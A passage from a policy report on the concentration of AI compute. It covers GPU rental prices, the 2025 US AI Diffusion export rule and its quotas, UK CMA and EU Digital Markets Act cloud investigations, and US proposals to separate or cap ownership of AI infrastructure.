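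How much a cap would reduce the world's computing power depends on what limits the supply. If TSMC's packaging lines and the memory makers are already producing all they can, another company will buy the chips that Microsoft does not, and a cap on Microsoft will reduce the total very little. If the limit is money, buildings or electricity, some of those chips might never be made or switched on, because smaller companies have more trouble paying for them.

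Recent experience points to limits both on buildings and power and on chips and memory. Nebius cut its 2026 revenue forecast because a site in New Jersey was behind schedule after the operator wound down its temporary power. IREN's delays came partly from a network upgrade that Microsoft requested. Even Microsoft trimmed its spending plans by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. These are problems with buildings and power, which a large company can often solve with money. But the hyperscalers have also signed most of the largest advance orders for chips and memory, which suggests they expect those to be scarce too.

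Rental prices show that demand has outrun supply despite the record spending. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, and prices for Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 did fall by about 23% early in 2026. They then recovered, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian-language report on data from the firm Ornn. By October the H100 cost 54% more to rent than in January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the same data provider, gives a rise of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, a 2024 chip. The figures are rough, partly because few prices are public. In mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

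Compute prices can be high even if the largest owners are not withholding supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which would raise prices under any market structure. Rising prices make a cap on building riskier, since a mistake that cut supply would hurt users more when compute is already scarce. They also reward companies that booked chips early, which are mostly the ones a cap would restrict.

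New cloud companies offer some evidence that the market corrects itself. EconoTimes found 34 providers advertising H100s. CoreWeave's revenue grew by 168% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its active power passed 1.7 gigawatts, about double its level at the end of 2025, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Allowing for more efficient chips, CoreWeave's computing power is probably growing at least as fast as the world total. The company raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter without running short of customers.

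But these companies are a limited check on the hyperscalers, because they depend on a few very large customers. In the September quarter, CoreWeave's largest customer provided 30% of its revenue and Nebius's provided 33%, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). The companies' filings do not name these customers. CoreWeave was more dependent on one customer in 2024, when Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue. CoreWeave also has about $46.9 billion of debt and lost $709 million in the quarter. A fall in demand would hurt it much sooner than it would hurt Google.

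Critics of the exemption can point out that concentration has risen despite entry on this scale. The share of the world's compute held outside the five hyperscalers fell from 37% in early 2024 to 29% at the end of 2025, although dozens of new cloud companies were operating by then. Large owners get discounts on chips, and some design their own. Their credit is also good enough that suppliers can borrow against their promises. Each of these advantages helps them buy more of the next year's output, and a rule that applies only to mergers leaves them in place.

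Investors may limit this growth before any regulator does. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than their operations brought in during the third quarter, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after it reported its results. Overbuilding differs from a merger that removes a rival because the company that overbuilds bears the loss itself. But nervous investors are likely to stop funding the weaker builders first. CoreWeave's shares had fallen about 42% in the month before its results, and it said it would not issue unsecured debt to pay for growth at current interest rates.

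## The 2025 US export rule that set percentage quotas for AI compute

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set percentage limits on where a company could keep its AI compute, but did not limit the share of the world total it could own. The limits covered chips a company had bought and installed itself, so they also applied to growth by building. The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply.

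### The quotas

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement for some. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely for use in those countries. China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other countries could still buy almost none. The quotas applied to the remaining 120 or so countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland.

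A cloud company from the United States or an allied country could apply for "universal" approval, which let it send chips to its own data centres in the middle group without a licence for each shipment. In return it had to observe percentage limits on its total AI compute:

- It could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- It could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.
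- If it was based in the United States, it could put no more than 50% abroad, including in allied countries.

A company could therefore reach the 7% limit in three middle-group countries and put 4% in a fourth.

### How the rule counted compute

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a unit the Bureau already used to decide which chips needed a licence. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. If the chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. H100-equivalents (H100e) are also based on peak 8-bit operations, so dividing a TPP figure by 15,800 usually converts it to H100e.

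The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines for approved companies under the rule defined a company's total as the combined TPP of the advanced chips owned by it, its parents and its subsidiaries. A chip counted only if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it also had enough performance for its area. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, just qualified at 4,992.

This definition settled some of the questions that make shares of compute hard to measure. Both the numerator and the denominator came from the company's own records, so the Bureau didn't have to estimate the world total, and a rival could not push anyone over a limit by retiring old chips. But a company that retired old chips at home would raise the percentage it held abroad. The definition also counted rented chips only toward their owner's total. The chips OpenAI rented from Oracle would have counted as Oracle's, leaving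 OpenAI with almost no compute of its own.

Buyers without universal approval faced fixed ceilings in the middle group:

| Who the ceiling covered | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer without a licence, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All buyers with ordinary licences in one country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One company with "national" approval in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
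| The same company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The law firm Perkins Coie also converted the country ceiling to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Nearly all of the oddly precise TPP limits convert to round numbers of H100s, so officials probably started with chip counts. The Bureau could double a country's ceiling if its government promised to protect the chips. Chips held by nationally approved companies did not count toward that ceiling.

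### A worked example

Suppose a US cloud company with universal approval owns 1 million H100e and plans a data centre of 100,000 H100e in Malaysia, a middle-group country where it has no other chips.

| How the company fills the site | Its total compute | Share in Malaysia | Within 7%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 100,000 H100e from the United States | 1,000,000 | 10% | No |
| Buys 100,000 H100e | 1,100,000 | 9.1% | No |
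| Buys 75,000 H100e | 1,075,000 | 7.0% | Yes |
| Buys 100,000 H100e and adds 329,000 elsewhere | 1,429,000 | 7.0% | Yes |

The company could have the full site once it owned about 1.43 million H100e (100,000 ÷ 0.07). If its compute tripled every year, as the world total did in 2025, it would reach that size in about four months. The rule also required 180 days' notice before the first chips went to a new data centre, so the notice period would have delayed a company growing that fast for longer than the quota.

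The company could instead rent the capacity from a local operator with national approval. The chips would count toward the operator's ceiling of about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025. But approved companies could not train the most advanced models in the middle group of countries without permission.

### Why it did not limit concentration

Each company's quotas were percentages of its own total compute, so the largest owners could place the most abroad. With their holdings at the end of 2025, Google could have put 350,000 H100e in one middle-group country, Microsoft 245,000 and Oracle about 70,000. All three could have added any number of chips in the United States, which would have raised their limits elsewhere. The rule did not cap a company's share of the world's compute, so even a company with 90% could have complied.

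The rule might have increased concentration in the middle group of countries. A small foreign cloud company without national approval had to share the country's quota of 50,000 H100-equivalents with every other licensed buyer, and approval was expensive to get.

The old FCC spectrum cap also covered a carrier's holdings regardless of how it had acquired them, but unlike the export rule, it limited the carrier's size relative to its rivals.

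### Reports, security and penalties

Approved companies had to report their chips to the Bureau every February and August, listed by facility and including any that had been lost, damaged or resold. They also had to report planned transfers between countries 60 days ahead, keep records for five years, and let inspectors examine their records and facilities. An applicant for national approval had to explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country. The Bureau suggested doing this by measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers.

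The rule also set detailed security requirements. Data centres had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours unless an alarm system could bring a response within 15 minutes. Companies had to vet staff with unescorted access and remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains.

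A company that broke the rules could lose its approval in one country or worldwide, and the Bureau could refuse it further chips. US export law also allows heavy fines and, for deliberate violations, prison sentences. Cutting off supplies was probably the strongest penalty, since a cloud company constantly needs new chips. The Bureau could block a shipment in advance, while the antitrust agencies usually have to persuade a court.

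The Bureau also had more legal freedom than the FCC, which lost its 30% cable cap because it could not justify the number. Export law exempts the Bureau from having to consult the public before it acts and from ordinary court review of whether a rule is "arbitrary and capricious". The Bureau said it had set the national ceilings about a year behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models, but it published no calculation for the 25%, 7% or 50% quotas.

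### The arguments over the rule

The Bureau defended the rule on national-security grounds. It feared that advanced models could help hostile governments or terrorists with weapons and cyberattacks, and it cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Officials also wanted friendly countries to benefit from AI, and argued that the rule would not affect most trade. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet. The Bureau said the three-year schedule of ceilings would give companies predictability.

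The percentages make more sense as a way to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries than as a way to prevent smuggling. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that smuggling into China was already substantial, so the concern was reasonable. But it is a weak reason to limit an American cloud company's own data centres, which are easier to inspect than a local reseller's warehouse.

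Nvidia and Oracle warned that the rule would push foreign buyers toward Chinese suppliers, according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. Seven Republican senators made the same argument in a letter to the commerce secretary in April 2025. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, complained that the rule put Israel in the same middle group as Yemen. Oracle had a particular reason to object, because a company of its size would have reached the 7% limit with a fairly modest site.

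The warning about Chinese suppliers was weak in the short term. Chinese companies were smuggling in Nvidia chips at the time, so their domestic suppliers probably had few to export. The warning was more persuasive over several years, since a government that expects a fixed ceiling has a reason to help Chinese chipmakers establish themselves.

Governments objected to being in the middle group. The group included 17 of the EU's 27 members, and the European Commission argued that it was in America's interest to sell advanced chips to the whole EU without limits. But some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Anthropic was one of them, and wanted a lower threshold for purchases without a licence.

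### Abandoned before it began

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

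The formal repeal took another 18 months. A copy of the regulations on the trade website CustomsMobile still contained the 50% limit when checked on 26 August 2026. The Bureau removed the quotas in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As a result, nobody knows whether companies would have reported their chips accurately, or how much the quotas would have changed where companies built.

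The Bureau could write the quotas quickly because they did not need a vote in Congress, but this also let the next administration suspend them with an announcement. The 10% bank deposit cap has lasted since 1994 partly because only Congress can repeal it. The timing also hurt the export quotas. A new administration took office before anyone had built a business around them, so opponents only had to persuade it to drop its predecessor's policy.

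In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), lawyers at Gibson Dunn predicted that the concerns behind the rule would also motivate Trump's officials. Those concerns did lead to several new controls, but the lawyers were wrong to expect the quotas on approved cloud companies to continue.

### What replaced it

The first replacements were piecemeal. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider case by case whether to let China buy chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200. Press reports at the time described another percentage limit, under which a seller could ship China at most half as many units of a chip as it sold to American customers. This quota did not limit how many chips a buyer could hold.

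A broader draft would have given fast approval to shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Any organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have had to negotiate with the government and invest in the United States. The department withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the November 2026 rule followed the resignation of Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to an Nvidia customer. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

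The new threshold counts the compute a customer can use, whoever owns the chips. It includes access through intermediaries and adds up the compute of data centres that share work, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This closes the gap that the 2025 quotas left for rented compute, but the regulator needs more information. Suppliers have to check who owns a data centre's customers, and chips already installed abroad may need new permission if their use changes.

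Counting use may also need a firmer legal basis. The Bureau had advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers to remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The November rule is much less strict on American cloud companies than the quotas would have been. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based recipients that meet a monthly reporting requirement, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The company in the worked example could now put all 100,000 H100e in Malaysia without a licence, as long as it did not rent too many of them to Chinese customers.

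## Cloud regulation in Britain and the European Union: shares that trigger duties

The American export quotas would have limited where cloud companies could put their chips. Britain and the EU do not cap the size of these companies, but a regulator can impose special duties on one that becomes powerful enough. Britain's CMA and the European Commission have both investigated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but by early December 2026 neither regulator had made a final decision to apply the special rules to either company.

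### What the CMA found in the cloud market

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, studied the cloud market first. It found that customers had trouble switching providers or adding a second one, and in October 2023 it asked the CMA to investigate, despite opposition from Amazon and Microsoft, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. A market investigation lets the CMA examine a whole industry and recommend or order changes without showing that any company broke the law.

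The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well. The CMA split the market into infrastructure services, such as processing and storage, and platform services, which customers use to build and run their own software. It estimated shares for Britain and the European Economic Area together and published them as ranges.

| Provider | Infrastructure, 2024 | Platform, 2024 |
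|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40%, rising | 20–30%, rising slightly |
| Amazon | 30–40%, falling | 10–20%, stable |
| Google | 5–10%, rising | 5–10%, rising |

Even at the bottom of these ranges, the HHI for infrastructure would be at least 1,825 (30² + 30² + 5²), just above the US agencies' threshold of 1,800 and well above the HHI for AI chip ownership. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and the CMA expected their lead to last.

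Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. One reason is that providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their clouds. These fees make up the largest share of the bill for smaller customers and those that store a lot of data. Each cloud also has its own features and interfaces, so a customer that moves may have to rewrite software and retrain staff.

Microsoft's software licences are a separate problem. Many companies run Windows Server or Microsoft's database software in the cloud, and Amazon and Google have to pay Microsoft to offer those products. The CMA found that they can pay more than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. If Microsoft charged its own customers £100 and charged Amazon £120, Amazon would have to charge more than Microsoft or lose £20 on each sale.

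The CMA cleared two other practices that smaller rivals had complained about or that might tie customers in. It found that rivals could profitably compete against discounts for customers who promise to spend a certain amount, and that free credits for new customers were not yet harming competition.

The CMA illustrated the possible cost to customers by assuming that prices were 5% above the competitive level. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, so on that assumption they would have paid £10 billion in a competitive market and overpaid by £500 million. The CMA did not measure an overcharge of 5%, and it found that some prices had risen and others had fallen. Spending had been growing by nearly 30% a year, and if that continued, the same assumption would give an overpayment of about £850 million for 2026.

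The investigation dealt less with AI chips. The CMA treated renting them as a separate activity, not a substitute for ordinary cloud services, and noted that it had few customers, mainly AI developers. It concluded that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud, though it expected AI to matter more to customers in future. Its remedies therefore addressed the problems of ordinary businesses, which mostly involve leaving a provider rather than getting enough chips.

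### Strategic market status

The group that ran the investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services. Parliament created this status in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. According to The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026), the CMA can designate a company for a particular digital activity if it meets three conditions:

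- It has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity.
- It has a position of strategic significance.
- Its turnover is above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain.

The test sets no market-share threshold. The turnover condition only excludes smaller companies, and Microsoft's revenue of about £247 billion is nearly ten times the worldwide threshold. The CMA has to establish the other two conditions with evidence, and must look at least five years ahead to decide whether the company's power is entrenched. It has nine months to do this, and a designation lasts five years.

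Designation lets the CMA impose conduct requirements on a company, but does not itself change the company's size or imply that it did anything wrong. Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business?* describes these requirements as bespoke legal obligations. In June 2026, for example, the CMA required Google to let publishers stop its search service from using their content in AI features, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The CMA can also order broader changes, which could in principle include selling part of a business. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

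A designated company must also report some deals before completing them. The duty covers deals worth at least £25 million that raise its holding in a company with British business to 15% of the shares or votes. The reports could reveal some minority stakes that need no American filing. Google, which the CMA designated in 2025, would probably have to report raising its stake in Anthropic from 14% to 15%. But the duty would not have covered Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, because OpenAI had no British business then.

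### Why the CMA chose Microsoft's software instead

In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to investigate either company's cloud for strategic market status, at least for the time being. Its chair, the former Amazon executive Doug Gurr, took no part. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) describes the steps that Amazon and Microsoft had offered instead:

- Customers who leave for another provider, or who move even one service, pay no egress fees for 180 days. The previous limits were 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon.
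- Customers who use two clouds at once pay no more than cost to move data between them.
- The companies will connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.
- Microsoft will set up a formal process for rival clouds to request technical changes, as Amazon already had.

The companies agreed to write the fee terms into British customers' contracts, so customers could enforce them in court, but the CMA could not. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* called the commitments non-binding. If they fail, the CMA would have to start a nine-month investigation before it could impose anything.

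The board made no such bargain on software licences, where it saw no material progress. It decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and the Copilot AI assistant, partly because Microsoft was adding AI to programs that most British offices already used and the board wanted rival AI tools to work with them. It also thought that a software designation would be the quickest way to address the licensing problem. According to Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), the CMA proposes to treat cloud services as an "adjacent activity" that Microsoft could distort through its power in software.

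In October 2026 the CMA provisionally decided to designate Microsoft for its business software, which about 20 million people in Britain use each month. The consultation has closed, and the deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). The CMA may act on the bundling of security products and customers' freedom to run their Microsoft licences on other clouds, among other areas.

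The CMA also reported that Amazon and Microsoft had carried out much of what they promised on the cloud, but that customers still faced barriers. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) reports that in November it asked software developers about two technical obstacles to working across clouds, including the systems that control who can log in and what they can do. The CMA will next report on its progress in spring 2027. Microsoft welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that Microsoft's cloud position did not justify designation. That overstates the CMA's position, since the CMA is keeping a full cloud investigation under review.

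Opinions on the voluntary approach are divided. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, Macfarlanes expected critics to ask whether the CMA was underusing its powers. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* reported that Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, said voluntary arrangements would not have a real impact. In *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, praised the decision not to open an investigation.

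The companies changed the exit terms within months, faster than they would have under a formal case. The CMA's market investigation had taken almost two years. But the companies had a strong reason to cooperate while the board was deciding whether to investigate them. They also gave up least on the advantage Microsoft gets from its software, which probably matters more to its business than egress fees do.

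### How the EU designates a gatekeeper

The EU's Digital Markets Act relies more on numbers. It applies to ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, app stores, social networks and cloud computing. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper for one of these services if it passes all of these tests:

- The company has had an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the past year.
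- It offers the service in at least three member countries.
- The service has had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission, which normally designates it as a gatekeeper within 45 working days. The company can argue that it is not a gatekeeper, so the thresholds work somewhat like the American 30% presumption for mergers. But they apply whether a company grew through mergers or built everything itself.

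Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the turnover and value tests, and both are already gatekeepers for other services. Their clouds had not reached the user thresholds, probably because those thresholds suit services that people use directly. Cloud companies sell mostly to other businesses. If a bank runs its app on Amazon's cloud, the bank is Amazon's customer, and the millions of people who open the app do not seem to count as users of the cloud.

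The Commission can still designate a service below the thresholds if it investigates and finds that the service is an important gateway with an entrenched position. It did this in 2024 for Apple's iPad operating system.

| | Britain's strategic market status | EU gatekeeper status |
|---|---|---|
| How size counts | Turnover, as a minimum | Turnover or value, plus user numbers |
| Who must prove market power | The CMA, in every case | The Commission, if the service is below the thresholds |
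| Duties | Written for each company | One list for all gatekeepers |
| Deals to report | Some stakes of 15% or more | Takeovers in the digital sector |
| Review | Status ends after five years unless the CMA renews it | At least every three years |

### The investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

The European Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing on 18 November 2025 (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two were to assess whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act despite missing its thresholds. The third was to assess whether the Act's duties can deal with unfair practices in the cloud.

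On 25 June 2026 the European Commission gave its preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be gatekeepers. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites the companies' turnover, the cost to customers of switching, and investment and capacity that seemed to have far outpaced competitors'. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts Amazon's share of the European market at 30% and Microsoft's at 25%, and attributes the figures to the Commission.

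The Commission found that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud, and that Amazon and Microsoft seemed to keep much of the extra demand from AI. Eleven months earlier, the CMA had concluded that AI played a limited role. Customers' habits may have changed in that time, but the Commission's finding is also provisional, and the companies have had the right to answer it.

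The Commission missed its target of finishing the two cases within 12 months. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter, reported on 30 November that the Commission would designate both clouds within weeks and add new conditions to the existing duties. The companies would then have six months to comply. Amazon objected to overlapping rules and said that Europe had healthy competition. Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring the growth of Google's cloud.

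Some of the Act's existing duties suit cloud services better than others. A gatekeeper must let users take their data elsewhere and must not make cancelling unreasonably hard. It also must not use private data that its business customers generate on the service to compete with them. This last duty could matter for AI, because FTC staff found that cloud companies had learned a great deal about the developers they invested in. But the requirement to offer fair terms of access applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks.

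The Commission can extend a duty from one listed service to another without new legislation from Parliament and the member governments. The third investigation could lead to such an extension, and its report is due by about May 2027, 18 months after the investigation opened, according to PPC Land's *EU opens cloud gatekeeper probes for Amazon and Microsoft*.

The EU also regulates switching through its Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025. The Act requires cloud companies, whatever their market share, to help customers switch providers, and from January 2027 forbids them to charge for it. Amazon and Microsoft offered British customers some of the same terms. If the main aim is to make switching cheaper, regulators may not need to single out the largest companies.

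### Adding AI models to the Act

The Digital Markets Act's list of covered services has included cloud computing from the start but does not include AI models. The Act required the Commission to review it by May 2026, and the Commission's consultation asked how the rules should deal with AI. Some campaign groups and members of the European Parliament want generative AI added to the list. The Commission can update duties itself, but adding a new kind of service would require amending the law.

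AI developers could meet the user thresholds more easily than cloud providers. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the 45 million threshold, and Microsoft's valuation of its stake implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. If the Commission treated ChatGPT as a search engine or virtual assistant, both on the list, OpenAI might qualify under existing law once it had met the user thresholds for three years. Anthropic might not qualify because it sells mostly to businesses, so a threshold based on consumers is a poor measure of which companies have the most capable models or the most compute.

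### Duties or a cap

Unlike the bank caps, both regimes count organic growth, but they let a designated company keep building, which is a large advantage when compute is scarce. A duty to let customers leave discourages building data centres only by reducing the profit from keeping customers who want to go. Regulators also need less precise figures than they would to enforce a cap. The CMA could conclude that Amazon and Microsoft were powerful from shares that it published only as 30–40%, but to enforce a 35% cap it would have to know whether each company was above or below 35%.

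A cap also might not solve the problem the CMA identified. If the law limited both companies to 30%, each could still deter customers from leaving by charging high exit fees. Duties address that barrier directly, and the threat of customers leaving might restrain prices even if few left.

However, easier switching does little to change who owns the capacity. Suppose that Amazon and Microsoft each have 35% of customers, and that 10% of all customers change provider every year, more than ten times the current rate. If customers choose new providers in proportion to size, more than half of those leaving either company go to the other. The two companies also gain most of the customers who leave smaller rivals. Their combined share would fall only from 70% to about 69% in the first year.

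Switching matters even less to the largest AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent from several clouds, so their main difficulty is finding enough chips. Egress and data portability rules would not oblige a cloud company to rent chips to a competing developer, and no cloud can rent out capacity it has already sold. Some American proposals include a duty to serve competing developers on equal terms, which would address the problem more directly.

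Some critics see dependence on a few companies as a harm in itself. In the Open Markets Institute's *European Commission to Investigate Cloud Computing Services*, Max von Thun argued that Europe's reliance on a handful of American companies undermines its resilience and sovereignty. Amazon could comply with every duty and still own the data centres that Europe relies on. The CMA says that the government should decide on sovereignty and whether to sponsor domestic capacity, and the government has said that Britain cannot "own the AI stack".

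The EU has a stronger power, but only as a last resort. If the Commission finds that a gatekeeper has broken its duties at least three times in eight years, it can order the company to sell part of its business or temporarily forbid it to make related acquisitions. So far it has only fined companies under the Act. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* lists fines of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and a total of €890 million for Google, about a quarter of 1% of Alphabet's annual revenue. President Trump's objections to the Act have complicated trade talks between the EU and the United States, so a step as drastic as a forced sale would hurt the Commission politically.

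## Proposed limits on owning AI infrastructure, and what a cap on compute would require

The EU can order a gatekeeper to sell part of its business only after repeated violations. Several American proposals would split up AI companies whether or not they had broken a rule. The proposals differ on which parts of a company to separate, and none limits the share of the world's compute that one company may own.

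### Jayapal's charter framework

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, much as national banks do, according to the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). These are the terms that matter most for ownership, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026):

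- Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new federal authority would approve smaller companies.
- Companies would need reapproval every ten years.
- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.
- Companies could not own stakes in each other, share board members or make exclusive bundling deals.
- An AI company could not run a search engine or social network, or own businesses in sectors such as retail and banking.

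The rule against owning both infrastructure and systems is a structural separation, which bars a firm from owning businesses at two specified levels of a supply chain. Congress imposed one on banks after the 1929 crash by separating commercial from investment banking. Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, confirmed on 1 December that Amazon Web Services would have to keep either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems and sell the other, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*.

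Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she argues that a federal charter for AI companies would end the largest technology companies' dominance of AI and let alternatives emerge.

The separation would change some companies far more than others. Google would have to separate DeepMind from its data centres, and probably both from its search engine. Meta and SpaceX train models on chips they own, so each would have to give up either its models or its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute and could carry on much as before, although Anthropic probably could not own the $21 billion of TPUs it has ordered. Microsoft would presumably have to sell its stake in OpenAI.

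But whichever company ended up with Google's data centres would still own about 25% of the world's AI compute. It would no longer have models of its own to favour, so rival developers might get fairer treatment, but it could still raise prices or decide whom to supply first.

The framework is not yet a bill, and it leaves "AI company" undefined. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its own servers could need a charter under a broad definition but not under a narrow one. Requiring Congress to vote on each large company would also expose every decision to lobbying. But the charter would make a compute cap easier to enforce, because it would give AI companies a permanent supervisor with power over their right to operate. That kind of supervision made the Fed's freeze on Wells Fargo easy to enforce.

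### Public ownership and a building moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders took a different approach in a bill introduced in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. Each company would have to issue enough new shares for a public fund to own half of it, and would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses.

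The bill counts data centres, AI chips and large models as one AI business, so a company could keep all three. Google's data centres and DeepMind would move together into a new company, which would still own a quarter of the world's compute. Jayapal's framework would split that company in two.

One very broad part of the separation clause would bar any entity engaged in any other business from holding an AI company. Read literally, that could stop pension funds and investment firms from owning shares.

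The public fund would itself concentrate ownership. It would hold half of every large AI company, so under the usual 25% test it would control all of their compute. The bill tries to limit that control by barring the commission that runs the fund from voting its shares in ways that coordinate competitors. This ban could be hard to enforce, because the commission would also put directors on every company's board and have to promote safety and worker welfare at all of them.

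Sanders has also proposed a halt to new AI data centres until federal safeguards are in place. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version with nine Democratic co-sponsors, but it has little chance in the current Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The halt would limit every company's growth, including that of small companies trying to catch up. Companies with large sites could probably keep installing newer chips in them, so the halt might increase the leaders' share.

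### Vanderbilt's separation and neutrality rules

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, contains the most detailed legal text, a sample bill whose ownership limits would take effect 12 months after it became law. A company that rents out computing infrastructure could not own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models or that sells software over the internet. If a company split up, the two resulting companies could not share directors or staff.

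The bill's test of control is stricter than the one in merger law. A company would control another if it had 25% of the other's shares, profits or board seats, or if it met a broader test that the government uses when reviewing foreign investment. "Beneficial interest" is broader and covers anyone with access to a company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategic decisions. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI before 2025 would clearly have qualified, and Google's right to consult and advise Anthropic might have too.

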